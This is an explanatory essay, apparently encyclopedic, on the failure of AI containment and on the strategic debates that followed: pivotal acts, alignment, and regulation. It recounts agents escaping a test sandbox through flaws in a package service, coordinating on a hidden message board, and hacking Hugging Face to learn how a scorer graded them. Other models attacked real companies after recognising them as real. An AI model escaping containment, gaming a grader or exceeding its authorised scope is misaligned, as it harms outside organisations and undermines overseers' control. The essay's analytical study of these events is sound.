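# Opposite strategic conclusions drawn from the failure of AI containment

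## What AI containment meant and what happened to it

AI containment is the practice of keeping an AI system from affecting the world except through channels its operators have chosen. From the 1990s on, long before any AI system needed containment, writers who worried about machines smarter than people discussed sealing such a machine inside an isolated computer and talking to it over a narrow link. This arrangement became known as an AI box. Developers instead connected their products to the internet and gave them tools. In 2026, AI models also reached the open internet from test environments that their operators believed were sealed, and broke into the systems of outside organisations.

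Many writers now treat containment as a failure but disagree sharply about what follows. Some conclude that safety can only come from aligned AI, which pursues what its developers or users intend and so is safe even when unconfined, or from using such an AI in one decisive act to stop every dangerous project. Others conclude that regulating AI is futile and governments should not try. A third group wants binding law enforced by states or a treaty. All three rely on the same few events, which differ from one another more than the word "failure" suggests.

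### The AI box

In its simplest form, the box is a computer with no network connection and a text terminal staffed by a person called the gatekeeper. The AI can answer questions, and it gets out only if the gatekeeper lets it out. Proponents hoped that people could question a superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) and study its answers before trusting it with anything else.

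The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued as early as 1993 that confinement was impractical because a mind that thinks far faster than its keepers would eventually come up with advice that looks helpful but incidentally sets it free. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, argued that the weak point was the person at the terminal. In a page about the box, he recounts an exchange with a sceptic who insists that he could always refuse to let the AI out. Yudkowsky replies that "humans are not secure", so a transhuman mind would make the sceptic want to open the box.

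They settled the matter with a game. Yudkowsky played the AI and the sceptic played the gatekeeper in a private text chat of at least two hours. The gatekeeper could decide beforehand never to let the AI out, and Yudkowsky could not offer any real-world payment for the AI's release. *The Singularity* (2014), an article in the student newspaper The Manitoban, dates the first game to early 2002 and identifies the gatekeeper as Nathan Russell, a computer science student. A second game followed with another opponent. According to Arepo's *AI in a box* (2011), in both games the gatekeeper had thought release unlikely or impossible but let the AI out, and the players published only that decision. Yudkowsky later wrote that he had played three more games for higher stakes, winning one and losing two.

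Three releases in five games is weak evidence. One persuader played all of them, his opponents volunteered, and outsiders cannot read what he typed. The games were meant to damage sceptics' confidence that they could hold firm, and they do. But they provide little evidence about a trained team working under rules that no single member can override, and none about an AI that attacks the computer instead of the person.

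That second danger got more attention in the following decade. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, found that all the main products programmers use to isolate software had shown critical security flaws within the previous two years. They added that unplugging the machine from the network would not stop an AI from tampering with the tests or the monitoring. They still wanted containers for testing an AI while researchers work on making it safe in itself, but they considered containment "not a long-term solution." Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, reports general agreement that such methods are temporary measures at best.

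So the specialists had mostly not promised a permanent box. They had hoped for one that would hold during testing.

### The impossibility result

Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues put the doubts in mathematical form in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021). They considered a procedure that would take any program and its input and report, always correctly and in finite time, whether running the program would harm people.

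If such a checker existed, it could also determine whether any program P eventually stops on a given input. Someone could write a new program that simulates P on that input and then, if P finishes, does something harmful. The new program would cause harm exactly when P finishes, so checking it for harm would reveal whether P stops. Determining this for every program and input is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can solve it, so the checker cannot exist. The argument treats a superintelligence as a machine that can run any program, which means that containing it with certainty would require such a checker.

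The proof shows that no single procedure can be right about all programs, but many procedures are right about particular ones. Yampolskiy, who is a pessimist about controlling advanced AI, gives the example of a simple tic-tac-toe program, which a person can verify from its source code. A checker could also be allowed to answer "don't know". An operator who runs only the programs it clears stays safe but turns away some harmless ones. The theorem also applies to an ordinary laptop, which can run any program (memory permitting), yet nobody takes Turing to have shown that a laptop in a locked room without a network cannot be contained.

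The result rules out a perfect method for screening programs in general before they run. Whether a particular barrier will hold around a particular system is an engineering question, and none of the events of 2026 depended on undecidability.

### From the box to the browser

In December 2021, Reiichiro Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI described WebGPT, a research model that answered questions by searching the live web through a text-only browser. They wrote that a model that could fill in forms might edit Wikipedia to manufacture a source for its own answer, and that training might then reward it for doing so. They judged the risk very low because the browser only allowed the model to run searches and follow existing links, and the model was far too weak to get around that limit.

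ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022 without web access. Within months it had many millions of users instead of one wary gatekeeper. In March 2023 OpenAI announced plugins that let it read web pages, run code behind a firewall, and connect to other companies' services for jobs such as booking travel or ordering groceries. OpenAI acknowledged that these connections brought new risks and described the limits on each tool.

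The limits then loosened. By 2025 OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic were selling agents, AI models that carry out multi-step tasks by operating software. Some clicked and typed in a web browser, while others wrote and ran code on the customer's machine. According to Fortune (2026), coding agents are among the first AI products that businesses will pay serious money for, because they can work unsupervised. Built In's *What You Can Learn From Anthropic’s No Good, Very Bad Week*, an opinion piece by an infrastructure specialist, describes systems that run code, open files and connect to outside services "with real privileges inside production environments".

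Something close to the Wikipedia example from 2021 has since happened. Willison (2026), a software developer who keeps a running list of such cases, cites the Wikimedia Foundation's finding that OpenAI agents had edited its wikis. The edits he describes were on practice pages and seem to have begun on 12 May 2026. He guesses that OpenAI was training the agents on research tasks and had given them web access that it thought it controlled.

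### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Laboratories still used isolation as a precaution for dangerous tests such as ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden string of data as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran ExploitGym to find out what its models could do and which safeguards they would need before release. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release was behind most of what followed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, according to Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators.

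To test the models' maximum capability, OpenAI switched off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests in its products and used versions of the models that refuse less. The tests also lacked the instructions and automatic review that restrain the commercial versions. OpenAI did not run the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, though it used them on much of its other internal work. The remaining safeguard was the sandbox, a set of isolated virtual computers without direct internet access. Its one permitted link was to an internal service from which the agents could install software packages.

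The isolation failed at that link when agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the package service to reach the internet. Agents that were meant to work alone also used the service to leave one another messages. Between 10 and 13 July, agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers, gained full control of at least one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also used a few accounts on other services. From 13 to 19 July, agents moved through OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI says none of this affected its products or its customers' data.

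Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said that they were after the test's solutions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours of making contact with one another. They went into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked because, as their reasoning logs show, they expected it to disqualify answers they had not earned. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the effort gained them nothing.

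The question of who noticed has an awkward answer for OpenAI. Its first disclosure credited its own security team with discovering the anomalous activity. The chronology it published in August is less flattering:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 4 July heavy agent traffic knocked out the package service. Security staff opened an incident the next day, closed some holes and rebuilt the service, without grasping what the agents had been doing with it. Testing resumed.
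- By 8 July agents had set up a new message board and were back on the internet.
- On 16 July Hugging Face, which had detected and stopped the intruder on its own servers, announced the attack without knowing whose it was.
- On 19 July an alert at OpenAI set off an investigation, and on 20 July staff connected the activity to Hugging Face. OpenAI said so publicly the next day.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, adds that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

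OpenAI has since estimated what the missing safeguards would have done. It says the standard ChatGPT set-up can reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during this test more than a hundredfold, and that the monitoring it had in place by August would have alerted security staff over a day before the break-in. The company made both estimates itself, after it knew what to look for.

For the outside review, two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They read some 1,300 agent transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files, with heavy help from AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all of the transcripts came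 from the last week. The review did not cover the earlier episodes in training, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own network, the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security damage or the company's planned remedies. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although the reviewers say that, except where they note it, nothing important to their conclusions was removed. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth around $400,000.

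The review is therefore good evidence about how the agents behaved. The public depends on OpenAI for information about the safeguards that were off and the intrusion into OpenAI's own network. Information about the damage at Hugging Face also comes from a post-mortem that company published in July.

### The other cases of 2026

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own logs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that in 141,006 test runs it had found three incidents in which its Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error at Irregular, an outside firm that builds such tests, had left the internet open. In one incident, the fictional target happened to have the same name as a real company. In another,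 a model published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems installed it. The two victims that Anthropic initially reached had not noticed the break-ins.

Anthropic initially called these cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had reason to think their targets were not real. It withdrew much of that view in a later assessment, which added a fourth incident from January 2026 and said that Anthropic should not have inferred what the models believed from what they wrote. When its researchers replayed the malicious package incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic still holds that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as planned.

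Meta's case became public in August. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports Meta's statement that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of its models internet access, and Irregular's reply that this was the "exact same" problem Anthropic had already disclosed. Google's case followed in September. Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that its Gemini model had broken into three companies. Willison notes that Irregular had run that test too, in May, and that Google said the model stopped each time it determined that the company was real. OpenAI has also disclosed an attack on a real website during a test at Irregular. The four developers' incidents all occurred in tests run by one contractor, so counting them as four independent failures would be a mistake.

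Commentators put some other cases under the same heading, though they differ in kind. In April 2026 an Anthropic model got out of a sandbox after researchers had instructed it to try, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026). In late July the UK government's AI Security Institute recorded 19 instances, in 122 test attempts, of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet, but the institute had deliberately given them internet access. *AISN #78*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an advocacy and research group, says that both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models "escaped". The word is accurate for OpenAI's models, but Anthropic's used access that everyone involved had thought was blocked.

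### Three separate facts

The phrase "containment failed" covers three things that happened for different reasons.

Developers never adopted isolation for their products. No company is known to have sold an isolated AI and then abandoned isolation because the AI escaped. Commercial products were open to the public from the start and soon had web access, and no law required otherwise. This is evidence of what companies choose when isolation is optional and would lose them customers, but not of how well isolation would have worked, because nobody tested it. The stronger claim that a useful AI cannot be isolated at all needs a separate argument.

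Developers also relaxed the limits they did set. The browser of 2021 could only follow links, but by 2025 agents were filling in forms and running code. Similarly, in tests, OpenAI kept a link open so that agents could install software, and the UK institute allowed full internet access. Babcock and colleagues had warned in 2017 that researchers would break something critical to security to work around an inconvenient container. These cases suggest that limits tend to loosen when they inconvenience the people who maintain them. After July, however, OpenAI tightened its sandboxes, extended its monitoring and held back its largest planned training run, and it describes the cost and delay to its research as significant.

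Finally, models breached isolation in tests. This is the only kind of failure that involves the strength of the barrier, and the two cases differ. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but its agents defeated it using flaws that nobody knew about, which is some evidence of what capable models can do to ordinary computer security. At Irregular the barrier was missing, which reflects more on the care taken by the people running the tests. In both cases the developers had removed other safeguards to measure raw ability, so neither shows how a fully guarded system would have fared. But the breaches happened during tests of dangerous models that nobody yet trusted, the one job for which specialists in the 2010s had thought containment suitable.

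## The argument for a pivotal act

Even a perfect box protects people only from the AI inside it, not from an AI that somebody else builds without a box. Yudkowsky builds on this problem in "AGI Ruin", a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle roughly the full range of problems people can.) In points 4 to 7, he argues that survival requires a pivotal act, meaning one large action, usually done with a powerful AI, that stops anyone else from building a catastrophic AI.

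Yudkowsky and his colleagues also use the term slightly more broadly, for any deliberate act that drastically raises the odds of a good outcome. One of their examples is an AI that copies fifty human researchers into software and runs them 10,000 times faster than real time, so that they do a year of thinking in under an hour. This would not stop other developers, but it would let the researchers study alignment without racing anyone. Its supporters made the definition strict to keep people from calling any mildly useful project pivotal because it might help indirectly. Most of the dispute since 2022 has been about the narrower kind of act, which shuts down everyone else.

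### The premises

The argument can be set out in six steps:

1. The means of building dangerous AI spread. The chips are everywhere, and researchers keep improving the algorithms and publishing them.
2. One builder who loses control of a sufficiently powerful AI is enough to kill everyone, including people who refused to build one.
3. If the leading developers all hold back, they only postpone this. Weaker and weaker actors become able to build such an AI unless progress in both hardware and software halts across the whole Earth.
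4. A developer who builds only a weak, safe AI does not stop anyone else from building a strong one.
5. No action is both easy enough for a weak, safe AI and big enough to stop everyone else.
6. So one of the first developers to have a powerful AI must use it to stop the others. That AI has to be aligned, because anything strong enough for the job is strong enough to kill everyone.

The numbering, the order and much of the wording are a reconstruction. Yudkowsky wrote a list of 43 points and called it poorly organised. In points 4 to 7, he assumes that one failure is enough, which he argues in point 3. The claim that the AI performing the act would be dangerous comes partly from point 9. In these points, he also doesn't directly compare how hard a pivotal act would be with how hard it would be to get governments to restrict AI, although the conclusion depends on that comparison.

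The full list is bleaker than these six steps. Yudkowsky thinks that nobody is on course to align an AI of the required strength, so he describes what survival would take but doesn't predict that anyone will manage it. His standard for "aligned" is also low, since he would accept an AI that performed the act with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

Yudkowsky's argument starts from the claim that AGI will spread to more actors, and his estimates of how quickly are guesses, not derived from data. In his 2022 list, he claims that two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, five others will be able to. In a written debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo in September 2021, which the two published as a transcript, he had estimated that in the best case only a very few actors would have AGI for between three months and two years.

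In a later session, Ngo pressed Yudkowsky on nuclear weapons. He imagined a pessimist in the 1930s predicting that within thirty years of the first atomic bomb, people would be building them in their back yards and governments would be too incompetent to stop them. Ngo admitted that he would have had no good answer at the time. Yudkowsky agreed that nuclear weapons had gone surprisingly well, but he expected AI to be worse. He noted that not every country can mine uranium and that centrifuges stayed hard to build. He also argued that AI, unlike bombs, would produce more and more wealth as its owners made it more powerful, until it reached some unmarked point and destroyed the world. He allowed that controlling AI chips might be more feasible if few companies can make them.

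Software is harder to hold back. Ngo cited an OpenAI estimate that better algorithms had made AI training 44 times more efficient in seven years. At that rate, a training run that needs 44,000 chips today would need only 1,000 in seven years. Yudkowsky accepted that the great powers could contain AI for those seven years if they controlled all the training chips, AI were less tempting to scale up, and the point at which it became dangerous were clearly marked. He thought that after another breakthrough on the scale of deep learning, they would have to control individual chips.

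This exchange is much better evidence for the spread of knowledge than for the spread of hardware, because governments can find out where chips come from. The claim that "restraint only postpones" also becomes a question of how many years the delay would last and whether they would be worth having, which the 2022 list covers only briefly.

### Why "burn all GPUs"

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is burning all GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models. In the 2021 debate, he described self-replicating nanomachines that spread through the open air and melt only GPUs. He offered the example as a measure of difficulty, though readers have often taken it for a plan.

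He thinks the real minimum is somewhat easier. The nanomachines would have to find chips all over the planet without damaging anything else, and aligning an AI to do this would take more work than necessary. He told Ngo he had another act in mind that would take less alignment work, but he did not name it. Every act he knew of was also far from politically acceptable, so he picked an example he could honestly disown when it outraged people.

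Yudkowsky uses the example to test proposed methods for aligning AI, asking whether a method could align a system able to shut down every GPU in the world. Often the method suits only systems too weak to do that, or it would fail on a system strong enough. He applies the same test to gentler uses of AI. He grants that it would be nice to have GPT-4 post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter, but argues that Facebook's AI laboratory could still destroy the world six months later.

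This benchmark is clear enough, but as stated it falls short of a pivotal act because factories would make more chips. Yudkowsky therefore added elsewhere that the nanomachines would also have to prevent anyone from building a system with more than one networked GPU. Critics replied that ordinary processors can do much of the same work, and that chip designers would study what the nanomachines detected and design around it.

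An engineer who joined the 2022 discussion raised a more general problem. On the hardware projects they had worked on, thinking of the solution was probably less than 1% of the effort. The rest went into building things, watching them fail and ordering new parts, often with a wait of 12 to 15 weeks. A secret factory for unheard-of machines would attract rivals and governments long before it produced anything. The engineer also pointed to Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges. Its makers knew exactly which equipment they were targeting, yet by the engineer's estimate it destroyed only about a tenth of the centrifuges, whereas a pivotal act has to reach every rival. A much more intelligent planner would waste fewer attempts, but nobody has shown that it could succeed without any failed attempts.

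Another weakness is that the act is undisclosed, so outsiders cannot check whether an AI built to perform it would be easier to align, whether the act would last, or whether it exists in any workable form. Another participant in the 2022 discussion said that an outside observer has to assign some probability to self-delusion.

Yudkowsky argues that an AI weak enough to be safe could not perform a pivotal act. If people could stop all dangerous projects with their existing means, they could do it today. Since they cannot, they would need an AI to work out something beyond them, and an AI able to do that would be too capable to be safe through weakness alone. Ngo suggested a possible exception, an AI that makes progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky replied that it would have to write AI code and model human psychology in detail, which he considered more dangerous than engineering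 nanomachines. Ngo then asked about an AI that only proves theorems. Yudkowsky said he would be extremely interested if theorems alone could save the world, but neither could name a theorem that would.

This reasoning leaves out jobs that humans understand well but that need more labour than anyone can pay for, such as reading the logs of every large data centre to see what it is training. A fairly weak AI might do that work cheaply. Yudkowsky would probably reply that the data centres' owners would have to let the inspectors in. He says people cannot solve the problem today because opponents at about their own level do not want it solved. But that reply would rule out a weak pivotal act mainly on a judgement about politics rather than on the limits of weak AI.

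### What the containment record adds

The argument would stand even if containment had worked perfectly. OpenAI could have fully contained its models in July 2026 without slowing down any other company or any future builder with cheaper hardware. The argument rests mostly on the spread of chips and algorithms, and the events of 2026 provide almost no evidence about that spread because they happened at a few of the richest AI developers in the world.

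The record matters in two narrower places, one of which is the requirement that the powerful AI be aligned. If isolation were reliable, a developer could keep an unaligned AI in a box, ask it for a way to stop everyone else, and use the answer. Yudkowsky rejects this in the same list, partly because of his old doubts about the gatekeeper and partly because people could not check such a plan for hidden consequences. The July breach makes relying on a box look worse, but it doesn't affect whether people could check the plan.

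The incidents also bear on the claim that one careless builder is enough to kill everyone. They happened at companies with large safety teams, not at the obscure builders a reader might have pictured before 2026, and some began with an ordinary set-up error. That makes it more likely that somebody will make a serious mistake. But the damage was limited and people repaired it, so the incidents are no evidence that a single mistake would be fatal to everyone. That part of the claim depends on AI far stronger than any on record.

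Developers' failure to isolate their products also fits the argument, since it shows that commercial pressure weakens voluntary caution. But supporters of binding law start from the same fact. It is a reason not to trust companies to restrain themselves, and it leaves open whether a government could restrain them.

### Critch's objections

Critch (2022), in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, argued against the step from "somebody must stop the others" to "the first developer must do it". Critch, an AI safety researcher who shares many of Yudkowsky's fears, accepted that AGI could cause human extinction, and that one project probably would if the world let them all run. But he had met at least a dozen people who seriously wanted an AI company to shut down its competitors by force, and he thought they were making the danger worse.

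Critch's first objection is that planning the act does harm before it happens. A company that plans to sabotage everyone else's hardware has to spend years hiring people who are willing to do that, as staff come and go. Outsiders stop trusting the company, and its employees start to distrust one another. Competitors learn of the plan and fear for their property and even their physical safety, so they rush to build powerful AI first and take more risks. Once the company has its powerful AI, it is under pressure to act before anyone can stop it, and perhaps before it knows that the AI is aligned. In a follow-up, he added that a chief executive would have reason to worry that such employees might one day decide the greater good required turning an AI on their own employer.

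Critch thought that humanity should develop the ability to destroy hardware in an emergency, for instance with devices that disable electronics using an electromagnetic pulse, but that AI companies should not be the ones planning to build it.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that Critch had listed the costs of one option without comparing it with the other. He argued that every route has problems, and that the two should be compared by how much each reduces the chance of extinction. Wentworth considered a unilateral act "a far easier problem" than getting the major governments to carry out an effective one together. He thought it was easier by several orders of magnitude, even after allowing for how rivals would react. Critch answered that Wentworth was still judging the act apart from the intention that has to come before it.

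Wentworth is right that a list of drawbacks can't settle the question without a comparison. But he gave no calculation for "orders of magnitude" either, and the drawbacks Critch lists affect that estimate. If rivals speed up when they learn of the plan, the leader has less time to align its AI and is less likely to succeed.

Other participants tried to weaken the objection. One doubted that pivotal intentions add much to the race, since companies already have plenty of other reasons to compete. The blogger Scott Alexander agreed that nobody should found a company to carry out a pivotal act, but suggested a norm that a well-meaning team should act if it finds itself able to. This would avoid years of open hostility, but it would also mean giving up preparation, which is a problem for an act that supposedly has to work on the first attempt. Rivals who know of the norm would also have some reason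 to fear any team that is ahead.

Another commenter asked what the team is supposed to do the next morning, when every government on Earth would regard it as an enemy. Unless the team could defend itself militarily, governments would destroy it and rebuild the chip factories in a more hostile world. The commenter concluded that the AI would have to be able to defeat every army, and that the team would then have to govern, or else win over the governments. An AI that could do all this safely did not look much easier to build than one that fully shares human values.

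A reply in the thread conceded that melting the GPUs once would not be enough, and suggested AI-driven propaganda or nanomachines that are very hard to eradicate. The commenter answered that the propaganda amounted to world government by another route and that people would find ways around the nanomachines. The suggestion that fared best was to copy well-meaning people into software and let them think for a thousand subjective years. The commenter said this might work, but an AI good enough at neuroscience to do it would have to be pretty general. The participant who suggested it had also heard someone argue that it was unworkable, but wasn't sure why. A pivotal act is supposed to have the advantage of needing less than complete alignment, and that advantage shrinks the more general the AI has to be or the more governing it has to do afterwards.

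### The gain-of-function comparison

Critch proposed bringing in outsiders instead. He argued that a company will probably develop other surprising abilities before it reaches AGI. It can demonstrate these to influential people who have no stake in the matter and had not believed in them, and those people can then help to regulate. He said there were many viable options, and one commenter asked him to name three of them.

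Wentworth answered with the example of gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. The world had not banned it, even though people had ideas for regulating it and scientists had demonstrated frightening results. He thought it should be much easier to ban than AI, since everyone knows what a plague is and no huge industry depends on the research. He asked how demonstrations would lead to a ban on AI if they had not led to one on gain-of-function research. Yudkowsky made the same point more scornfully. He called Critch's idea of emergency capabilities for destroying hardware "obviously impossible in real life" and told him to get gain-of-function research banned first.

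Critch partly agreed. He said that if he were betting from outside the universe, he might take Yudkowsky's side, but he did not think it productive to give up on getting mainstream institutions to cooperate.

The comparison is strong evidence against the idea that frightening evidence leads to regulation by itself, but it is one case, and the participants knew of others. In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky had pointed to the failure of the bioweapons treaties, and the researcher Carl Shulman explained that the great powers had not cared much about such weapons and so had not agreed to verification. The nuclear and chemical agreements did include verification, and Shulman said it had worked. He also described how AI could go the way of bioweapons, with governments signing a statement of principles and then building what they liked, which Yudkowsky found very plausible. A commenter on Critch's essay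 thought the great powers might see AI as a threat to themselves, because engineered pathogens threaten people more than governments, while an AI able to overthrow a government threatens the state itself.

Wentworth later wrote that he should lose at least some credit for his comment, though perhaps not much, because governments had moved marginally closer to stopping research into more capable AI over the previous year. There was still no ban, and he did not expect one.

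The Hugging Face attack has since partly tested Critch's mechanism. In his newsletter *AI #179 Part 2* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz reports that two members of the US Congress, Lieu and Moran, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, citing the incident as a reason. The bill would require large AI companies to be able to shut down a model, or cut off customers' access to it, on request or in a crisis. Mowshowitz puts the maximum fine at around $20 million a day and notes that a company could afford to pay it and carry on, so a court's power to order a shutdown matters more.

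This is roughly the sequence Critch expected, though it began with an accident rather than a planned demonstration, but it falls well short of what he needs. Introducing a bill is easy, and this one applies only to companies above a financial threshold. Yudkowsky's argument is about the smaller builders who come later, and requiring the largest companies to have an off switch would do little about them.

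### Many actors instead of one

Critch developed his alternative in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022). He agreed with Yudkowsky that no weak act would be enough and that humanity needed a large change of course, but he thought many institutions could each contribute a part. He imagined an "AI immune system" made up of a far more secure internet and a network of pulse emitters that physically disable any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it, but a "pivotal process" if several states and companies designed, built and installed different parts. He thought a pivotal process would be safer because the change would come piecemeal, and more feasible because nobody would have to fear a single group planning to remake the world, though he did not predict that it would succeed.

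Yudkowsky asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He wrote that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about such things being scary, and that Critch's version sounded milder only because it was vague.

Yudkowsky has the stronger argument on this example. An automatic system that destroys computers across borders needs either universal consent or force, even if many builders share the work. Another commenter noted that a system complex enough to recognise a rogue AI would probably be complex enough for the AI to hack. But one weak example does not refute Critch's general point. States that consent to a rule do not have to defeat one another to enforce it, and a company acting alone has no comparable way to make its act last.

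### What the conclusion cannot do without

The argument would still mostly hold if some of its premises were weaker, for example if three rivals caught up in four years instead of five rivals in two years. But it fails if no leader is far enough ahead to act before the others catch up. Many alignment researchers expected no such lead. They pictured gradual progress, several projects close together, and smaller disasters that would give people time to respond. On that view, one team may never be able to stop everyone else, and the useful work is to keep the careful projects ahead and catch failures early.

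The act's effect also has to last. Burning the chips once delays AI development only until the factories are rebuilt. Lasting control over who may build computers is itself a form of restriction, imposed by whoever controls the AI, and it needs monitoring and enforcement as a treaty would.

Above all, the argument requires that the act be more achievable than government restriction. Otherwise, the points about spreading hardware and careless builders, even if true, would support a treaty equally well. Wentworth stated this premise openly and defended it mainly by pointing to the lack of a ban on gain-of-function research. That is evidence that restriction is hard, but there is little evidence that the act is easier. Nobody in these debates showed that a particular act would work, and the person who made the argument famous thinks no one is on course to align the AI that such an act requires.

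A company acting alone would also face political problems. When someone asked Yudkowsky whether a major government would have to back the team, he said he could not see how anyone would realistically get into that position, even with the alignment problem solved. The best he could imagine was Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, forming an isolated team or making an emergency pact with Singapore. The questioner replied that larger governments would be very tempted to seize the AI from such a small state. Yudkowsky did not know how to solve the political problem, but he still considered it much less impossible than alignment.

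A pivotal act therefore requires solving alignment quickly and having some political support. Restriction requires far more political agreement but can begin before alignment is solved. The harder someone thinks alignment is, the worse a pivotal act looks compared with restriction. Few people think alignment is harder than Yudkowsky does, and The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn* reports that by 2025 he was calling for an international treaty to shut AI down.

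## The argument for aligned AI instead of restriction

A pivotal act needs an aligned AI, but many people who rely on alignment do not plan to stop anyone else from building AI. They reason that if nobody can confine a powerful AI and still use it, safety has to come from what the AI tries to do. Some developers add that powerful AI is coming no matter who abstains, so careful companies should be among those building it. Yudkowsky accepts the first claim but rejects the second.

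### Safe but useless

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain the first claim in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They grant that perfect isolation is easy, since somebody could bury the computers in a dozen metres of concrete and never let anyone near them. An AI isolated this way would be safe, but it could not cure cancer or invent anything for anyone.

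To get something out of the AI, its owners have to open a channel to it. Suppose the AI may talk to only one person, Alice, and the owners hope she will bring back technology that no human could have invented. Alice then has to carry out many steps she does not fully understand, which in effect lets the AI act in the physical world through her.

In Yudkowsky's old chat games, the AI won by persuading the gatekeeper. But even an incorruptible gatekeeper could not tell a cure from a cure with a hidden second effect. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the task to inspecting a machine built by aliens with a strong reason to trick the inspector. They conclude that an AI stops being safe once people let it affect the world enough to be useful. They think alignment could work in principle, but getting good outcomes from an unaligned AI in a box could not.

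The argument depends on Alice being unable to check what she receives. That is plausible for a machine beyond human understanding, but not for a mathematical proof, which a simple program can verify line by line without trusting its author. A lot of useful work falls in between. The dilemma therefore gets worse as AI's work becomes harder for people to review, and it applies better to superintelligence than to the products of 2026. It also has little bearing on tests, where the developers mainly need a score, and it gives nobody a reason to build the AI in the first place.

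### The attempt or the escape

After July 2026, commentators applied similar reasoning to the incidents. Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* (2026) that "a stronger box is not the answer." He wanted developers to fix the training that produces such behaviour, but added that nobody knows how to do this. When Anthropic's cases came out, he proposed in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* (2026) that an AI fails the test if it tries to escape or tries to hack a system it should know is real, whether or not it succeeds.

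Whether a model escapes a sandbox depends partly on the sandbox, and Mowshowitz assumes that every practical barrier has undiscovered flaws. As models get better at finding these flaws, a sandbox that held last year offers less reassurance. Whether a model tries to escape is better evidence about the model than whether it succeeds, and the model may behave the same way in a product that has no sandbox.

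Mowshowitz even objects to extra layers of protection that operate silently during these tests, because they would hide the behaviour the tests are supposed to reveal. He still wants a good sandbox. He says that before a dangerous test, developers should ask the model to try to reach the internet and report any success, and keep fixing the sandbox until the model reliably fails.

By this rule Anthropic's models failed too, although they had not needed to break out. In one incident, four runs attacked the same real company. In each run the model eventually recognised that the system was real but did not stop for that reason, and in two it decided that the company must be part of the exercise. In another incident, a model scanned about 9,000 real targets and broke into one before it realised its mistake and stopped. Mowshowitz adds that no model alerted Anthropic in any of the test runs with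 open internet access, though he accepts that in many of them the model probably never noticed.

The rule works better for finding misalignment than for ruling it out. An attempt to escape shows that something is wrong, but a model that suspects it is being watched might wait. Mowshowitz himself warns that hiding bad behaviour helps with almost any goal.

### "Only doing what it was told"

Other commentators thought the models had been obedient. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, said the best case was that an unrestricted model had followed its instructions. In a personal blog post, *The OpenAI "rogue AI" that wasn't*, ndurner argues that OpenAI set the goal, supplied the tools, switched off the guardrails and left a network path open. On this account, the models maximised the reward instead of doing what the designer wanted, as reinforcement learning (training by reward)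 teaches models to do.

The instructions count against the simplest version of this. Greenblatt and the other outside investigators found that agents were told to use one specific vulnerability and warned that other methods would fail. The agents discussed this limit extensively and went to great lengths to get around it. They realised that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope and unethical. A few agents saw what was happening on the message board and refused to take part, so the test conditions did not force every agent to join in.

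The obedience reading does have some support, though the agents took some of their orders from one another. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because its user had asked it to exploit the assigned target, not Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate with other agents on some tasks, and one researcher told the investigators that this might explain why they accepted each other's assignments.

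The tests also pushed agents towards cheating. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also found that its training had rewarded some earlier probing of hidden files and network settings.

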